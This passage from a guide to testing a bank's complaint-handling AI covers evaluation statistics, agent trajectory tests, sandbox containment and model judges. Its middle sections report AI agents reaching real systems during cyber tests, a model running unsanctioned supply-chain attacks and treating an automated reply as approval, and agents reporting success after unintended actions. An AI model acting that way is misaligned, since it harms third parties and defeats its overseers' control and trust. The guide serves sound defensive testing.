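The first system makes random errors, so the bank could reduce them by running it several times and taking the majority decision. This would not help the second system, whose developers have to find out what the complaints it gets wrong have in common.

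Real systems fall in between. In CAISI's hijacking tests, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate across the malicious tasks only from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The agent must have resisted some tasks far more consistently than others.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of NIST's report AI 800-3 from February 2026, describes a similar difference in ordinary questions. A group of language models scored roughly 83% on average on two sets of tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other asking whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more from one question to the next, which the average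 did not show.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

AI 800-3 distinguishes two measures that evaluators often report as a single number. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the exact questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be almost the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because a different set of questions might have given a different result.

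The bank can see how much this matters by testing the drafting assistant on 100 complaints, five times each. Suppose that 90% of the letters are correct and the correlation within a complaint is 0.5. The variance of a single result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, half of it between complaints and half within them:

- For benchmark accuracy, only the variation within complaints counts. The standard error is √(0.045/500), or 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 88% to 92%.
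- For generalized accuracy, the choice of complaints adds to the uncertainty. The standard error is √(0.045/100 + 0.045/500), or 2.3 points, and the interval is about 85% to 95%.

Even unlimited repeats would narrow the second interval only to about 86% to 94%, while adding 100 more complaints would narrow it to about 87% to 93%. The bank should use generalized accuracy to decide whether to release the system, because future customers won't send the same 100 complaints. Benchmark accuracy is enough to tell whether a new prompt does better than the old one on a fixed test.

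NIST also demonstrates *generalized linear mixed models*, a standard statistical method that few AI evaluators use. The method estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it required more assumptions about the data. On one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had given. The bank should therefore not rely on staff to guess which complaints will be hard for a model.

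The method would probably add little to the bank's release decision, because it needs a reasonable number of both successes and failures, and a system ready for release should produce few failures. The method would be more useful for choosing among several language models that have all answered the same questions.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) sets out preliminary, voluntary practices for automated benchmarking of language models and agents. The practices are in three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft focuses on model capabilities, but many of its practices also apply to robustness.

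*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is supported by ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. Three of its principles are that evaluators should make results comparable, test under conditions close to real use, and balance the number of items and trials against the cost. The Network says that scoring should always be the same, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the best each model can do. The bank should test the exact prompt it plans to use, because it needs to know how the model will perform for customers, not how well it could perform with a better prompt.

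AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft, with no sign of a final version by early December. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, and the International Network was still linking to it in July. Any final version may have a different number, because a related NIST draft from 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801 as part of a new series.

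### Setting the acceptance criterion

The bank should write each criterion as a limit on the system's plausible failure rate, and compare that limit with the upper end of the confidence interval. Many teams have no such interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that almost none of the tools for small-scale AI evaluation quantify uncertainty. It adds that statistical tests on uncorrected scores from a language-model grader are especially dangerous, because the grader also makes mistakes.

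The acceptable failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. The bank might accept unsupported claims in up to 5% of the drafting assistant's letters, because staff read every letter. It might accept wrong decisions in only 1% of the refund agent's cases, which would mean 20 wrong decisions a week, costing at most £4,000 at £200 each. Suppose that each system fails in 6 of 300 different complaints. The observed rate is 2%, and the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%. The assistant passes because this is within its 5% limit, but the agent fails because even its observed rate is above 1%.

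Percentages are of little use for adversarial prompts. The 3/n bound applies to cases like those in the sample, but an attacker looks for cases the testers missed, as in the adaptive attacks by Ma and colleagues. The bank should therefore treat any successful attack or disclosure of confidential data as a fault to investigate, however many other runs were clean.

The effect of ordinary rewording is worth measuring separately. Testers could write five versions of each of 60 complaints and compare how often the decisions differ across the versions with how often they differ across five runs of the original. If they differ much more often across the versions, the wording affects the decisions, and the model's randomness does not explain the gap. Rewordings of the same complaint are correlated, so they add no more to the sample size than other repeats do.

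Testers should run the same 300 complaints through each new version of the language model, because the old results describe the previous system. They should then compare the versions complaint by complaint. If the old version failed on 6 complaints and the new one fails on 6 others, the failure rate is still 2%, but the outcome has changed for 12 customers.

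## Testing an agent's plans, tools and actions

The refund agent can pass all six core tests and still be unfit for release. Suppose it opens three other customers' accounts before it finds the right one, then correctly refunds £35 and writes an accurate letter. It has still read the private records of three people who never complained. To find this fault, testers have to grade the agent's trajectory as well as the result.

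### Why the trajectory becomes the thing tested

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, define a trajectory as a series of triples, one for each step:

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

The state, s, is what the agent holds and the condition of its surroundings. The action is written a, and the record, m, contains details such as the time, the tool and the version of each source. In step 6 of the £35 complaint, the state includes two identical fees and no earlier refund, the action is a payment order, and the record includes which fee policy the agent had fetched. A log of actions alone would show the payment but not whether the agent had good grounds for it.

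Mirto and colleagues mapped 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. They describe five mismatches between the assumptions of simple software testing and the way agents behave:

- *Determinacy*: testers expect the same test to give the same result. The refund agent may check the policy first in one run and the account first in the next.
- *Decomposition*: testers expect sound parts to add up to a sound whole. The account search and the payment tool may both work, and the agent may still use them in the wrong order.
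- *Specification*: testers expect exact requirements. "Never pay more than £200" is exact, but "pass difficult complaints to staff" is not.
- *Environment*: testers expect to hold the surroundings still. In live use, a branch might refund the fee by hand while the agent is still working on the complaint.
- *Time*: testers expect a system that passed before release to stay correct. The agent's tools, policies and memory all change afterwards.

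Mirto and colleagues accept that several of these problems are old. Engineers have long tested distributed software that behaves differently from run to run and control systems that react to a changing environment. Agents are harder to test because nobody can list all the paths they might take. Their tools are also described in ordinary language, which someone can reword without any test failing, and their memory lets one run affect another.

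Ordinary tests are therefore still needed. The bank should check that the payment tool rejects a payment of £201 and that the account search returns the right fields, but it also has to test the complete agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, emphasises that the whole engineered system, not just the model, delivers the capability.

### What the research covers

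The 262 papers are unevenly spread. Mirto and colleagues assigned each one to a main subject:

| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour: whether the agent acts competently and consistently | 105 |
| Safety: whether it stays within acceptable risk | 61 |
| Several agents: whether they work together acceptably | 47 |
| Regulation: whether outsiders can review the evidence | 35 |
| Time: whether the evidence stays valid after changes | 14 |

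The bank will therefore find plenty of published work on scoring an agent but little on how long a good score remains valid. The gap seems to be widening. There were 14 papers on behaviour before 2025 and 91 from 2025 onwards, while there were seven on validity over time in each period.

Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contributed a benchmark or scoring method. None contributed an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim such as "this agent is safe to release" to the evidence for it. Across the collection, 175 papers used simulated environments and 54 used real ones.

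Mirto and colleagues counted papers but did not appraise their quality, so the 105 papers on behaviour may contain worse methods than the 14 on time. One reviewer did all the screening, starting from 4,767 records, and nobody checked a sample of the rejected papers. A second reviewer agreed with 86% of the subject labels but saw only papers that had passed the screening.

The search method affected some of the numbers. Without the papers found only in the engineering database IEEE Xplore, the share on regulation falls from 13% to 4%. The contrast between behaviour and time is fairly dependable, because behaviour was the largest group in every version of the count and time was the smallest or tied for smallest.

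### Six tests for the refund agent

The bank adds six tests to the core set. The last one applies only if it splits the work between several agents.

| Test | Case | Log needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | The bank has already refunded the fee once | First plan and every revision | No search for an earlier refund before payment |
| Tool choice and parameters | The customer has two accounts, with the duplicate fee on one | Every tool call with its exact values, and the raw reply | Right tool, wrong account or sum |
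| Permission limits | The customer wants the refund paid to her sister | Accepted and refused requests, from the payment system's own log | Any attempt to pay the sister, even a blocked one |
| State carried between steps | The complaint also mentions a husband's account number | Values the agent holds after each step | Account in step 6 differs from the one in step 2 |
| Stopping and escalation | The account contradicts the complaint | Reason for stopping, number of steps, confirmation that staff received the case | Payment before the hand-over, or endless searching |
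| Hand-offs between agents | One agent investigates and another pays | Each message as sent and as received | A fact the investigator found is missing from the message |

*Plans* are hard to grade because several can be good. The refund agent can query the account, fetch the policy and search earlier complaints in any order, so a test that accepted only one sequence would fail five of the six good ones. Rules about order work better, for example that all three lookups come before the payment and the letter comes last. Software can check these rules in every run. It should check them against the steps the agent took, because an agent can plan a search and then never do it.

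For *tool choice*, Mirto and colleagues suggest measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's tool calls that were correct, and recall is the share of the necessary calls that it made. The £35 complaint needs six calls. If the agent makes seven, five of them necessary, its precision is 71% and its recall 83%. These percentages don't show which call is missing, and skipping a second look at the policy matters far less than skipping the search for earlier refunds. The bank should therefore report recall separately for each tool.

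A tool call can have wrong parameters and still fall within a limit. Suppose the agent means to pay a customer £35 but sends 35 to a payment tool that expects pence. The customer gets 35p, and the £200 cap doesn't block the payment because the sum is too small. The cap would only catch the opposite mistake, sending 3,500 to a tool that expects pounds.

Testers should also make the tools fail. The most revealing case is when the simulated payment system pays the £35 but returns a time-out error. An agent that tries again without checking will pay twice, so it should query the account first and carry on if the refund is there. The bank can also give each refund a reference number and have the payment system reject a second order with the same number. If it does, the test should confirm that the second order is rejected.

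*Permission limits* need two tests. First, the tester who logged in as the agent to look for forbidden records also tries every prohibited action. Then testers give the agent cases that tempt it to take those actions itself. A blocked attempt is still worth investigating, since the agent may next time find a route that nobody thought to block.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions. A *near-miss* is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable risk of it. The agencies treat an action that results from a prompt injection as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident.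 The bank should record both prompt-injection events and control incidents but keep them apart, because an agent deceived by an attacker needs a different remedy from one that oversteps by itself.

*State* can be wrong or out of date. To test for outdated state, testers refund the fee by hand after step 2 and see whether the agent checks the account again before it pays. If the agent keeps memory between complaints, they can also run complaint B alone, then straight after complaint A. The decision on B should be the same both times.

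Tests of *stopping and escalation*, like tests of refusal, measure both how often the agent continues when it should hand over to a person and how often it hands over needlessly. According to CIO Dive, joint guidance from government agencies calls for human approval of actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. Testers should confirm that the agent waits for approval before acting and does not, for example, send a payment order together with the request to approve it.

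The bank also needs to test its stop button. If an operator presses it between steps 5 and 6, no refund should go out. If she presses it just after step 6, the customer has a refund but no letter, so staff need a list of such half-finished cases.

*Hand-offs* can fail even when every agent does its own job well. The experts Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed described this problem in choosing hospitals for a trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements and another correctly fetches past recruitment figures, but the hand-off leaves out whether each hospital has capacity now, so the ranking is misleading. At the bank, an investigating agent might find both the duplicate fee and the earlier refund, but pass on only "duplicate fee, £35". The paying agent would then refund the fee a second time.

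None of these tests should rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says an agent sometimes takes an action nobody intended and then reports that the task went fine. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an executive of Mitiga, another security firm, recommends that companies keep logs where the agent cannot alter them and treat the agent's report as an unverified claim. Both work for companies that sell security, but their advice takes little work to follow. The payment system already records every order, so software can compare that record with the letter to the customer.

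### How errors add up over a long run

Longer runs give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of an error, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. The chance that a run of n steps contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Steps in a run | Runs with at least one error | Out of 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | about 155 |
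| 20 | 18.2% | about 364 |
| 40 | 33.1% | about 662 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right makes a mistake in about a third of its 40-step runs. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2% would bring that down to 7.7%.

The formula is useful as a warning but not reliable for prediction. It fits best when a system works through fixed stages and cannot return to an earlier one. Mirto and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that extracts findings, classifies their urgency and drafts a note. An error in extraction carries through both later stages undetected.

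Many agents can correct their own mistakes. If the refund agent notices and corrects 80% of its errors before they do any harm, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error. The share of affected runs falls to 1.6% for eight steps and 7.7% for 40. Recovery is easy after a bad search but much harder after step 6, when the refund has been paid.

Errors also cluster in difficult complaints. If the agent makes errors in 10% of its steps on one complaint in ten, and none on the other nine, the average error rate is still 1% per step. But only 5.7% of eight-step runs and 9.9% of 40-step runs contain an error, because runs on easy complaints contain no errors, however long they are.

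One error can also cause others. This does not change the share of runs with at least one error, which depends only on how often a first error occurs, but it adds errors to runs that already have one. The number of steps is not fixed either. An agent that has misunderstood a complaint may keep searching, so an unusually long run can be a sign of trouble.

The bank should therefore measure failures over whole runs and use the formula only for comparison. If graders find errors in 1% of steps but only 3% of eight-step runs fail, the agent probably recovers from many errors, or many of them are harmless. If 12% fail, the graders are missing something, perhaps because each step looks fine by itself. Testers should base their confidence in the result on the number of runs, not steps, because steps within a run are not independent.

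Testers can test recovery separately by starting the agent at step 5 with a planted mistake, such as another customer's account number in its notes, and counting how often it detects the mistake before paying. This is much quicker than waiting for the agent to make the same mistake on its own.

### How the tests change as autonomy rises

The same tests need different cases at different levels of autonomy. The three columns below correspond roughly to levels A5, A7, and A8 and above on VITAL's ladder, and each column also includes the tests in the columns to its left.

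| | Advises | Acts within pre-approved limits | Pursues a goal freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at the bank | Recommends a refund to staff | Pays refunds of up to £200 under fixed rules | Has the goal of reducing complaints and chooses how |
| Plans | Do the reasons support the recommendation? | Do all required checks come before payment? | Does the plan serve the purpose of the goal or only its wording? |
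| Tools | Does it read the right records? | Are the account and sum right, even after a tool fails? | Does it combine tools in harmful ways? |
| Permissions | Is it unable to change any record? | Does each limit hold at its edge, such as £200 and £201? | What can its logins reach if it ignores its instructions? |
| Stopping | Does it admit that evidence is missing? | Does it hand over at every listed point? | Does it stop in a situation that nobody listed? |
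| Length of test | One recommendation | One complaint from start to finish | Days of unattended work |
| Test environment | Copies of records | Simulated payment system | Sealed copies of every connected system |

The refund agent belongs mostly in the middle column, but it writes its own plans, so the bank should also use the questions about plans and logins from the right-hand column.

Long runs deserve particular attention in testing. Zack Korman, head of the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that an agent in a back-and-forth chat is unlikely to commit a crime in the background, but the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long task with a difficult goal and walks away.

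ASD (2026) recommends introducing agents progressively and increasing their autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The bank could first let the refund agent propose refunds, then let it refund duplicate fees of £35, and only later let it pay refunds of up to £200. Each stage supplies only part of the evidence needed for the next. For example, a trial in which the agent only proposes refunds can't show how it handles a payment that times out.

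### When the test environment is the hazard

The bank has to run these tests in an environment where the agent's actions have no real consequences. In 2026, several organisations discovered that test environments they had believed safe were not. The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test through a previously unknown flaw.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber security tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake had left the test environment, provided by the security firm Irregular, connected to the internet. The models took the real systems for part of the exercise because the prompt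 said they had no internet access.

OpenAI found the same fault in tests that Irregular had run on OpenAI's models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website while believing the site was simulated. The connection was already open, so the model did not have to escape from anything.

Only three of the 141,006 runs involved an escape, so a reviewer who read the logs of 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. Testers therefore need software that monitors every outgoing connection.

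The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, AISI ran one cyber test 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual cyber safeguards, took two. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

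*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes weaknesses in the test set-up: AISI had not stated the scope of the task, nobody monitored the runs live, and the tasks were nearly impossible. An agent that cannot succeed by permitted means has more reason to try others, so hard tests need stronger containment than easy ones.

A badly configured environment can also distort the results. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, a mistake in the simulated network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so they solved a somewhat easier problem.

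### What the guidance advises

On 12 November 2026 ASD published guidance on this problem. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* is for organisations that test cyber capabilities, especially where a model can run code, use credentials or reach a network, or where testers have weakened its safeguards. It does not cover systems in live use. Its main recommendations are:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
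- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly
- test the emergency shutdown, and make sure that operators can isolate systems
- fix weaknesses, and use the lessons of earlier incidents in later tests

ASD also cautions against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. In the Irregular cases, for example, a prompt telling the models they had no internet access did not disconnect them, and it made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real targets as fake.

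In more detailed practices from October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use test infrastructure and a strict *allowlist*, which permits connections only to named systems. They also advise developers to expect agents to find configuration mistakes frequently. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should place *canaries*, decoys that no legitimate task would touch, to reveal an agent that has strayed. After an incident, operators should check that the monitoring, network limits and shutdown work before restarting. The agencies want runs to start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

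All this advice is voluntary, and it was written for much more dangerous tests than the bank's. The refund agent's testers have no hacking tools to hand out and no reason to switch off safeguards. Their most likely accident is copying a settings file that gives the test version the live login for the payment system. The 540 runs of the core tests could then send out as much as £108,000 of real money.

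The bank could adapt the guidance as follows:

1. Build a copy of the agent's surroundings with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money.
2. Create logins that work only there and expire at the end of each day.
3. Allow connections to the named test systems and nothing else.
4. Have a person try to reach the live payment system and the internet from the agent's machine, and confirm that both attempts fail.
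5. Add an invented account that no test case needs, with an alert if anything opens it.
6. Stop a trial run halfway, and check that it really stops.
7. Delete the whole environment after each batch of tests and build a new one.

Step 4 takes a few minutes and addresses the mistake behind the Anthropic and Irregular cases. It would not have helped against the unknown flaw in the Hugging Face case, so the bank also needs the alert and the stop button.

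### Testing whether an agent stays within its task

In a *scope test*, the tester gives an agent a task and watches whether it acts outside the permitted area to complete it. AISI ran one on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so no action could reach a real system. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

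The model had instructions only to complete a cyber security test. AISI counted how often it went on to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
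| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the task explicitly to a list of local systems. Even so, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a simulated internet target in a few runs. The bank therefore needs other limits on an agent as well as clear instructions.

GPT-6 Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who counted requests for permission as a sign of caution would have ranked GPT-6 Astra as the safest of the three.

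The bank cannot use these percentages to predict how its refund agent will behave, because the task was hacking, the classifiers were off, and the refund agent has far fewer tools. The test's design is more useful to the bank than the percentages are.

To adapt it, testers could write a complaint about a joint account that the agent's login cannot open, and plant an invented staff password in an earlier complaint. The agent cannot resolve the case by permitted means, so it should pass the case to staff. Using the password is a failure, even if the customer gets the correct refund. Testers should run the case with and without an explicit reminder of the scope. If the agent behaves well only with the reminder, the bank is relying on one sentence in a prompt to keep the agent out of other people's accounts.

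A second case tests approvals. The agent asks for permission to pay £250, and the reply tells it to use its judgement. The agent should keep waiting, since nobody has approved the payment. It is safer for the payment system to require a code that only staff can issue, because the payment then doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message.

### When a model recognises a test

AISI considers *simulation awareness* the main limitation of its September results. GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same things outside a simulation.

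Most people worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, and that the bank would then release an agent with undetected faults. The incidents of 2026 show that a model can also mistake real systems for a simulation and do things it would otherwise avoid.

Each of Anthropic's three incidents involved a different model, and the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached working systems and continued anyway. Mythos 5 correctly noted that it was on the live internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation after all and never reconsidered. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, although Anthropic said that even this model had gone further than the company would have liked. One incident per model is too little evidence to tell whether newer models are generally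 better at this. AISI is still unsure how far the agents in its July test understood that they were acting in the real world.

The bank can at least remove the obvious clues. A customer called Test User 14, an account with no other transactions, or a payment system that always answers instantly would reveal the test. Invented customers should have several months of untidy transactions, and complaints should keep their spelling mistakes. The instructions should never mention a test or a simulation. An agent that has learned to expect pretend money might later treat a real payment as pretend.

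Testers can also measure whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. They run the same complaints twice, once in the realistic version and once with plain signs of a test. If the agent hands over 95% of contradictory complaints with the signs and 80% without them, the 80% is the better estimate for live use, and the gap is a fault to investigate. If the two rates match, the agent may behave consistently, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

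Searching the agent's written reasoning for words such as "simulated" or "evaluation" will find some of these cases, but a model can detect a test without writing that down. The bank should therefore rely most on limits that hold whether or not the model detects a test, such as a payment system that blocks a £201 payment in both testing and live use.

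## Judging outputs and outcomes

Every test so far depends on someone being able to tell a good result from a bad one. For the drafting assistant, the bank needs written criteria and a way to apply them to thousands of letters. It needs different criteria for what the refund agent does to a customer's account.

### Scoring a letter

A *rubric* is a list of criteria with a question for each. Applied to a letter from the drafting assistant, Grant Thornton's criteria could look like this:

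| Criterion | Question | A letter that fails | Who or what can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it answer this complaint? | Gives general tips on avoiding overdrafts | Software for obvious cases, otherwise judgement |
| Support in the evidence | Do the complaint and the policy back every statement? | Quotes a £40 fee when the policy says £35 | Software for sums and dates, otherwise judgement |
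| Completeness | Does it give the decision, the reason and the next step? | Omits how to appeal | Software for required sections |
| Clarity | Would the customer understand it on first reading? | Buries the decision in the fourth paragraph | Judgement |
| Tone | Is it polite and neutral? | Blames the customer | Judgement |
| Editing effort | How much must staff change before sending it? | Staff rewrite half of it | Software, by comparing the draft with the letter sent |

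The bank shouldn't average the scores. A letter that gets 5 out of 5 for everything except support, where it gets 1, averages more than 4 even though it gives the customer false information. It is safer to make relevance, support and completeness pass-or-fail, and to use a scale only for clarity and tone.

Grant Thornton treats editing effort as a practical indicator of reliability but gives no way to measure it. Measuring it in minutes is most useful for deciding whether the assistant is worth having. If staff need six minutes to write a letter and two to correct the assistant's draft, 2,000 letters a week take about 67 hours instead of 200.

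Counting changed words is easier but can mislead. Correcting £53 to £35 changes only one figure but prevents a serious mistake, while someone who dislikes the assistant's style may rewrite three harmless paragraphs. Drafts that staff send unread get a perfect score because nothing was changed. The bank should ask staff to record why they made each change, and have a second person independently correct a sample of drafts.

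### What software can check

IMDA recommends rule-based checks where the criteria are objective. These checks take little compute and always give the same result for the same text, but they miss different wordings of the same thing. For example, a search for "we will refund" won't find "you'll have the money back by Friday".

Some standard metrics, such as ROUGE and BLEU, measure how much a text overlaps with a reference answer. They are a poor choice for judging replies to complaints, because a letter that promises £53 instead of £35 overlaps almost perfectly with the correct one.

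For the rest, the bank can use people or a *model judge*, a language model that grades another system's outputs. A model judge can grade large amounts of open-ended text, but IMDA warns that it may have the same weaknesses as the system under test. Training a judge for one criterion tends to make it more consistent, but it may then be of little use for anything else.

### Setting up a model judge

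The bank could set one up in five steps:

1. Write a yes-or-no question for each criterion, with examples of letters that pass and fail. Give the judge the complaint and the policy as well as the letter. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, so that it has less reason to invent a verdict.
2. Have experts label a sample of letters as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agree beforehand how to settle disagreements.
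3. Run the judge on the same letters. Its *sensitivity* is the share of good letters it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad letters it rejects.
4. Improve the questions where the judge and the experts disagree, then measure both rates again on letters that played no part in the improvement.
5. Use the two rates to correct the judge's pass rate on all the other letters.

Many teams stop at step 3 and report only how often the judge agrees with the experts. That figure can be high even for a useless judge. If the experts pass 86% of letters, a judge that passes every letter agrees with them 86% of the time.

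*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. A judge that accepts 98% of good letters and rejects 60% of bad ones agrees with the experts 93% of the time. Chance alone would produce 79% agreement, so its kappa is about 0.66.

The largest study of the problem, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that human experts have compared, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but some of that gap probably has another cause, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people scored as ties, while kappa appears to include them. With the chance agreement of one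 third that the study assumes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the study reports 0.48.

The study also shows that a judge's performance on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on others. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. The bank therefore has to test a judge on the bank's own letters.

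### Where model judges go wrong

For the bank, the most worrying bias is a judge's tendency to approve. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges generally accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. This weakness had little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The models are now at least a year old and the task was not letter-writing, so the bank can't assume the same rates, but it should expect its judge to be weakest at rejecting bad letters.

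Adding judges helps less than expected. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised the rejection rate to 30.9%, and the group still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes can add little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries made up only of Qwen3 models. By the design-effect formula used earlier for repeated runs, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or about 1.04 independent votes.

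A judge that compares two letters, for example one from an old prompt and one from a new prompt, can have other biases. One is *position bias*, a preference for whichever text comes first, or for whichever comes second. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable. High repeatability doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first letter would also be perfectly repeatable.

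Position effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. MiniMax M2.7 leaned towards one position by only 2 percentage points in those tests, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that it reversed 14.7% of its verdicts on a different dataset when the order changed. The bank should show the judge each pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie.

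The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges, but they used only one set of instructions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* padded answers with harmless text and measured a bias of about 0.13 in the strongest judges and 0.55 in the weakest. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families, and that style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 before any countermeasures. These scales aren't comparable, so the bank should run its own check by adding polite padding and headings to 50 letters that experts have labelled and counting how many verdicts change.

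Judges may also rate text from their own model family more highly, so the bank would be better off using a judge from a different supplier than the drafting assistant.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose that the judge passes 90% of the week's 2,000 letters, and that step 3 gave a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%. The judge then passes 98% of good letters and 40% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good letters:

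0.90 = 0.98 × θ + 0.40 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the general formula:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

θ = (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58 ≈ 86%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. In numbers of letters:

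| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,690 | 34 | 1,724 |
| Bad | 110 | 166 | 276 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

The raw pass rate implies 200 bad letters, but there are about 276. The correction estimates how many bad letters passed but doesn't identify them, so the bank can't use it to decide which letters are safe to send.

The result depends heavily on specificity. If the judge rejected only 25% of bad letters, the same 90% pass rate would mean that 65% of letters were good. With the original rates, the raw score is too high when fewer than about 95% of letters are good. Above that point it is too low, because the judge rejects more good letters than it passes bad ones.

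The judge's sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If they come from 100 good and 100 bad letters, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of roughly 81% to 93%. If experts instead labelled 200 letters chosen at random, without any judge, the interval would be about 81% to 91%. For a single estimate, using this judge is therefore no more precise than having experts label the same number of letters.

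Lee and colleagues found the same for the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between model answers. On AlpacaEval, where judging may be easier, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to beat human labelling alone.

Finding 100 bad letters is also slow, because experts would have to read about 725 randomly chosen letters. They could plant errors in good letters instead, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The correction works even if the labelled sample contains an unusual share of bad letters, as long as the judge flags them at the same rate as bad letters in actual use.

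### When the system changes but the judge does not

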